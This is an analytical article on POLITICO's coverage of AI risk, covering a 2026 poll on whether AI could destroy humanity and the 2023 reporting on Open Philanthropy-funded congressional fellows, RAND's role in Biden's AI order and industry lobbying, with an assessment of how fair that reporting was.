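POLITICO published its own poll on AI risk on 16 September 2026. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Seventeen per cent called the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent called it "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

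| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| "Almost certain" | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

The exact wording of the main question is unclear. The Express Tribune and Landymore wrote that AI "could" destroy humanity, while Hashim and colleagues quoted the phrase "will destroy humanity". This matters because it is easier to see a moderate risk that something *could* happen than that it *will*. "Moderate" is also vague, since one person might mean a 5 per cent chance and another a 50 per cent chance. Without the moderate answers, the share falls to 37 per cent. Landymore's headline about a "terrified" majority overstates the results.

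The timing may have pushed the figures up. An Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei's essay was only days old. But two other polls suggest the worry was real. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though it takes less to be concerned than to see a moderate risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

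The gap between Harris and Trump voters is probably new. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

POLITICO also polled Americans on whether AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, which DFD had earlier doubted. About half thought they do, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. The public was apparently more willing to believe the industry than the experts DFD had consulted were.

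AI was still a minor voting issue. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime. They also said Democrats were still putting affordability first in their campaign for Congress, and linked to a POLITICO story of 15 September as support.

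## How did POLITICO report on AI safety as a lobbying interest, and was it fair?

On 13 October 2023 POLITICO published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* by Brendan Bordelon, who had moved from Morning Tech to the Tech Influence beat. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists for policy jobs, placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a major funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

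### The fellows and their funding

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter that summarised Bordelon's article four days after it was published, reported that each of the three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows funded by the group worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

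Open Philanthropy's own records support the core of this. A grant page lists the cost of the 2022 group as $2,869,940 and names 15 fellows with their hosts. Only five worked in government, including two in the Senate. The other ten went to think tanks and similar bodies, such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

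Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. The comparison is imperfect, because a fellow in a Senate office can help draft a bill, whereas a lobbyist has to ask someone else to do it. Still, "took over Washington" is a big claim for a programme of this size. Lazzaro went further and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's 2021 public call for applicants to the programme, which listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's likely duties.

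Lazzaro, following the article, cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for the placements. The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but it applies less clearly to Congress. Its definition of a federal agency, on GovInfo, names several legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of members or committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies", so the omission doesn't settle whether the Act covers those offices.

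The ethics rules of the two chambers look like a better explanation for the fellows in Congress. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) allows fellows with outside sponsors, such as a foundation, provided the fellowship is mainly of educational benefit to the fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) has a similar test and says that a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. In one of its examples, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may work for the Science Committee, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company. How to apply this test to a foundation is much less obvious, because a foundation's interest in a bill may be a belief about what is good for the world.

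### The December follow-ups

In December 2023 POLITICO turned to Senate AI fellows funded partly by technology companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six fellows that year. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists their hosts as five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, and the Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the programme's funds, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, a summary of POLITICO's report. POLITICO noted that AAAS usually relies on the federal government or scientific foundations for such programmes.

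Two of Schumer's three lieutenants therefore had one adviser funded by Open Philanthropy and another funded partly by the industry. It looks more as if the senators wanted technical help and took it from whoever would pay for it than as if a single network was capturing the Senate.

Bordelon next wrote about the role of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the government, in President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and senior scientist Jeff Alstott had both come from the White House. POLITICO reported that RAND staff gave the administration "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $15 million that year. Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees worried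 about its work on AI.

According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defended the work as part of RAND's job of doing and sharing research. An AI researcher told POLITICO that a body is an "influence operation" if it recommends key provisions first rather than just helping officials carry out their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the phrase. The distinction is a good one, but it depends on whether RAND or the White House first had the idea for the reporting rules, which is hard to determine because two former White House officials were at RAND.

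The story about Congress and RAND was less solid. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had written to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI Safety Institute, and POLITICO reported the letter as a warning over a grant to RAND. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details about funding methods and oversight, while DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) made RAND the focus. POLITICO closed the series at the end of the month with a feature on effective altruists in Washington.

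### How Digital Future Daily told it

DFD covered the RAND story on 18 December in Schreckinger's interview with Bordelon, headlined *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Schreckinger asked some of the questions a defender of RAND would have asked, such as whether think tanks weren't supposed to be close to governments, and what the problem was if the funders didn't dictate recommendations.

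Bordelon answered that Open Philanthropy gives so much money, with so few conditions, that people in Washington find it difficult to refuse. He said this makes those who think extinction gets too much attention hesitate to say so on the record, and think tanks end up repeating one another in an "echo chamber". Schreckinger also asked whether the altruism was a disguise for ordinary industry lobbying. "I don't think it's an either/or," Bordelon said, adding that even critics consider most of these people true believers. A few sentences later, he said an "easy" explanation for the money was that the industry was using talk of the end of civilisation as a "deliberate distraction" from rules on privacy, bias and copyright. He gave no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with what he had just said about true believers.

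The interview was fairer about the wider field. Bordelon described a rival faction, the "effective accelerationists", who think AI will be transformative and good, and linked them to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Schreckinger suggested that they were just another group of rich investors who wanted less regulation. Bordelon also spoke up for researchers who expect AI to develop in fits and starts like other technologies, a view that he said attracted little money. But nobody from Open Philanthropy or RAND spoke, and RAND's defence was limited to one sentence in a question. In answer to the last question, Bordelon said effective altruists were more likely to swap thought experiments online than to hold masked rites at the full moon.

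### The argument and its evidence

Across the articles and the interview, the case against the network runs roughly like this:

1. Donors who worry about AI's long-term dangers pay for policy staff.
2. The staff bring those worries into the offices that write AI policy.
3. Officials then give less attention to harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy.
4. The rules that result, above all licences for building powerful models, favour OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies, some of which have ties to the donors.

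POLITICO documented the funding well, and the ties to AI companies are real. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to the Chronicle. Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic. The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by the time he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Matheny sat on both Horizon's board and the trust that oversees Anthropic.

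Mike Levine, a spokesman for Horizon's main donor, Open Philanthropy, told POLITICO that Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants until they could set up their own organisation. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. The 2021 call for applicants weakens these claims of independence for the first group of fellows. It was in Open Philanthropy's name, was aimed at people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and required the foundation's agreement before a fellowship could be renewed. Horizon was probably more independent of the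 foundation after it became a separate nonprofit.

A funder doesn't need to give fellows instructions if it selects people who already share its concerns. That makes it likely that fellows raised long-term risks, but it doesn't show that they changed a bill. The accounts of the October article describe where fellows worked but not what they wrote. Zwetsloot said fellows worked on subjects as varied as technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity, and one helped run a federal programme that sent out free COVID tests. The RAND article has stronger evidence of influence because it connects particular people to particular parts of an order.

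The claim about present harms rests mostly on critics' opinions. POLITICO itself attributed the concern to critics in October, when it called the emphasis on long-term risk "a focus critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules". Bordelon's account of a chilling effect is plausible, but it is hard to count people who are afraid to speak on the record. Biden's order also fits the claim poorly, since it had sections on privacy, civil rights and workers as well as the part RAND helped with.

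On licensing, POLITICO quoted experts on both sides and could not settle the question. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, said that few companies could meet the requirements of a licensing regime, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine argued the reverse, saying that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, while start-ups with less dangerous systems would escape them. Both were predicting the effects of a law that did not exist, and who was right would depend on its details. A high threshold based on computing power would spare most small companies at first, but it would also hinder any that tried to catch up. Bordelon gave the critics the last word by following Levine's argument with the statement that many AI experts disputed it.

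### Insinuation and disclosure

Effective altruists objected to the October article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They felt that it made routine grants sound sinister and treated their worries about AI as frivolous. One expert in the article asked what the claims about long-term risk were based on and how likely they were to come true. These are fair questions, but the article did not mention that effective altruists had written about them at length. Some of those who objected accepted that the financial ties between the foundation and AI companies deserved scrutiny.

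The complaint about tone is largely right. "Billionaire" appeared in the headlines of the October article, the RAND article and the DFD interview. The word describes the money accurately, but it invites suspicion before readers learn what the money paid for.

The best defence of the series is that the public had no good way to find out who was paying the fellows. A Senate supervisor must report the source and amount of a fellow's outside pay to the Ethics Committee, according to *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The House has no such rule. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* adds that the House therefore cannot track who funds its fellows, even though its rules forbid work that benefits a sponsor. Horizon had a fellow on the House Science Committee, and a reporter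 who names the funder in such a case provides information missing from the official record.

Congress can still reasonably accept the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation from a group that advises donors, says that less than 1 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go into government, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. The evaluation was meant to attract donations to Horizon, but the shortage is real. Outside donors will probably keep funding experts until Congress pays for its own, which is a reason to publish every fellow's funding, including the AAAS fellows'.

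### What others did with the series

Semafor covered the same story a week after POLITICO's October article. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in the capital within months, most with links to effective altruism.

Conservative outlets gave POLITICO's findings a different slant. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing", and The New American wrote that the network had "tentacles". The most consequential reader was Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny demanding documents about RAND's role in the executive order, and he cited Bordelon's reporting repeatedly (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also noted that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee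 in September 2023. That is consistent with POLITICO's account, but also with the White House having already agreed with Alstott.

Much of the rest went beyond what POLITICO had reported. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it never was, and cited a Bordelon article in support. He also placed RAND's work inside a supposed plan by the Biden administration to censor Americans through AI rules. The expert critics in POLITICO's reporting had complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms such as bias, but Cruz used the reporting on RAND to attack an order he thought too concerned with "woke" standards and disinformation. POLITICO can't control how politicians use its work, but a series with more about the fellows' actual work might have been harder to distort.

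### Scrutiny of the other side

Bordelon covered the safety groups again in February 2024, in *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp Up Lobbying*. In May he covered their opponents in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict rules, along with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

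An EA Forum commenter complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as "business as usual but philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious". The headlines partly support this. They described safety groups as "doomsayers" backed by billionaires, but described a campaign that also had a billionaire backer as a "wave of AI lobbyists". The article about that campaign was tougher than its headline. It called the campaign an "influence web", named its backers and said that it had already led key lawmakers to soften their rhetoric.

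It had better evidence than the October article in one respect, because it had named lawmakers describing their own views. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, had spoken with IBM and its allies for months, and told POLITICO that licensing was "the wrong path". His co-chair, Ted Lieu, had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI but now wanted to know what specific harm a law would stop. Lieu may have changed his mind for reasons unrelated to the lobbying.

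In December 2022, before any of this coverage, POLITICO reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration. That report and the December 2023 one on the AAAS fellows make it hard to argue that the newsroom cared about outside money only when effective altruists gave it.

By 2025 the industry's spending far exceeded the Horizon grants. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants to make Congress friendlier to companies such as OpenAI and sideline the "AI doomers" who ask for more regulation, according to Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms*. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart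 of the industry’s AI fight* traces the network's tactics and staff to the crypto industry's earlier campaign. DFD covered the start of that campaign in the same edition as the Bordelon interview, reporting that crypto super PACs with money from Andreessen Horowitz had raised $78 million.

Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill and then ran for Congress. One of the network's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay that cites federal election filings. The ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and accused him of "powering" deportations, rather than addressing AI safety. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. A Lonsdale family fund also appears in the Chronicle's list of Horizon's donors, and if it belongs to the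 same Lonsdale, he has given money to both sides.

The essay also repeats a claim that members of Congress were being told to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of similar treatment. Like the chilling effect Bordelon reported in 2023, the claim is attributed to unnamed people in Washington and deserves the same caution.

It is unclear whether POLITICO examined Leading the Future's donors and consultants as closely as it had examined Open Philanthropy's. The desk kept covering the industry's side, including the leaked draft order against state AI laws in November 2025. But the story about the order showed what the industry's allies wanted, while the 2023 series had investigated who was paying whom. That question became more pressing in May 2026, when, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and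 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped talk the president out of signing an executive order on AI.
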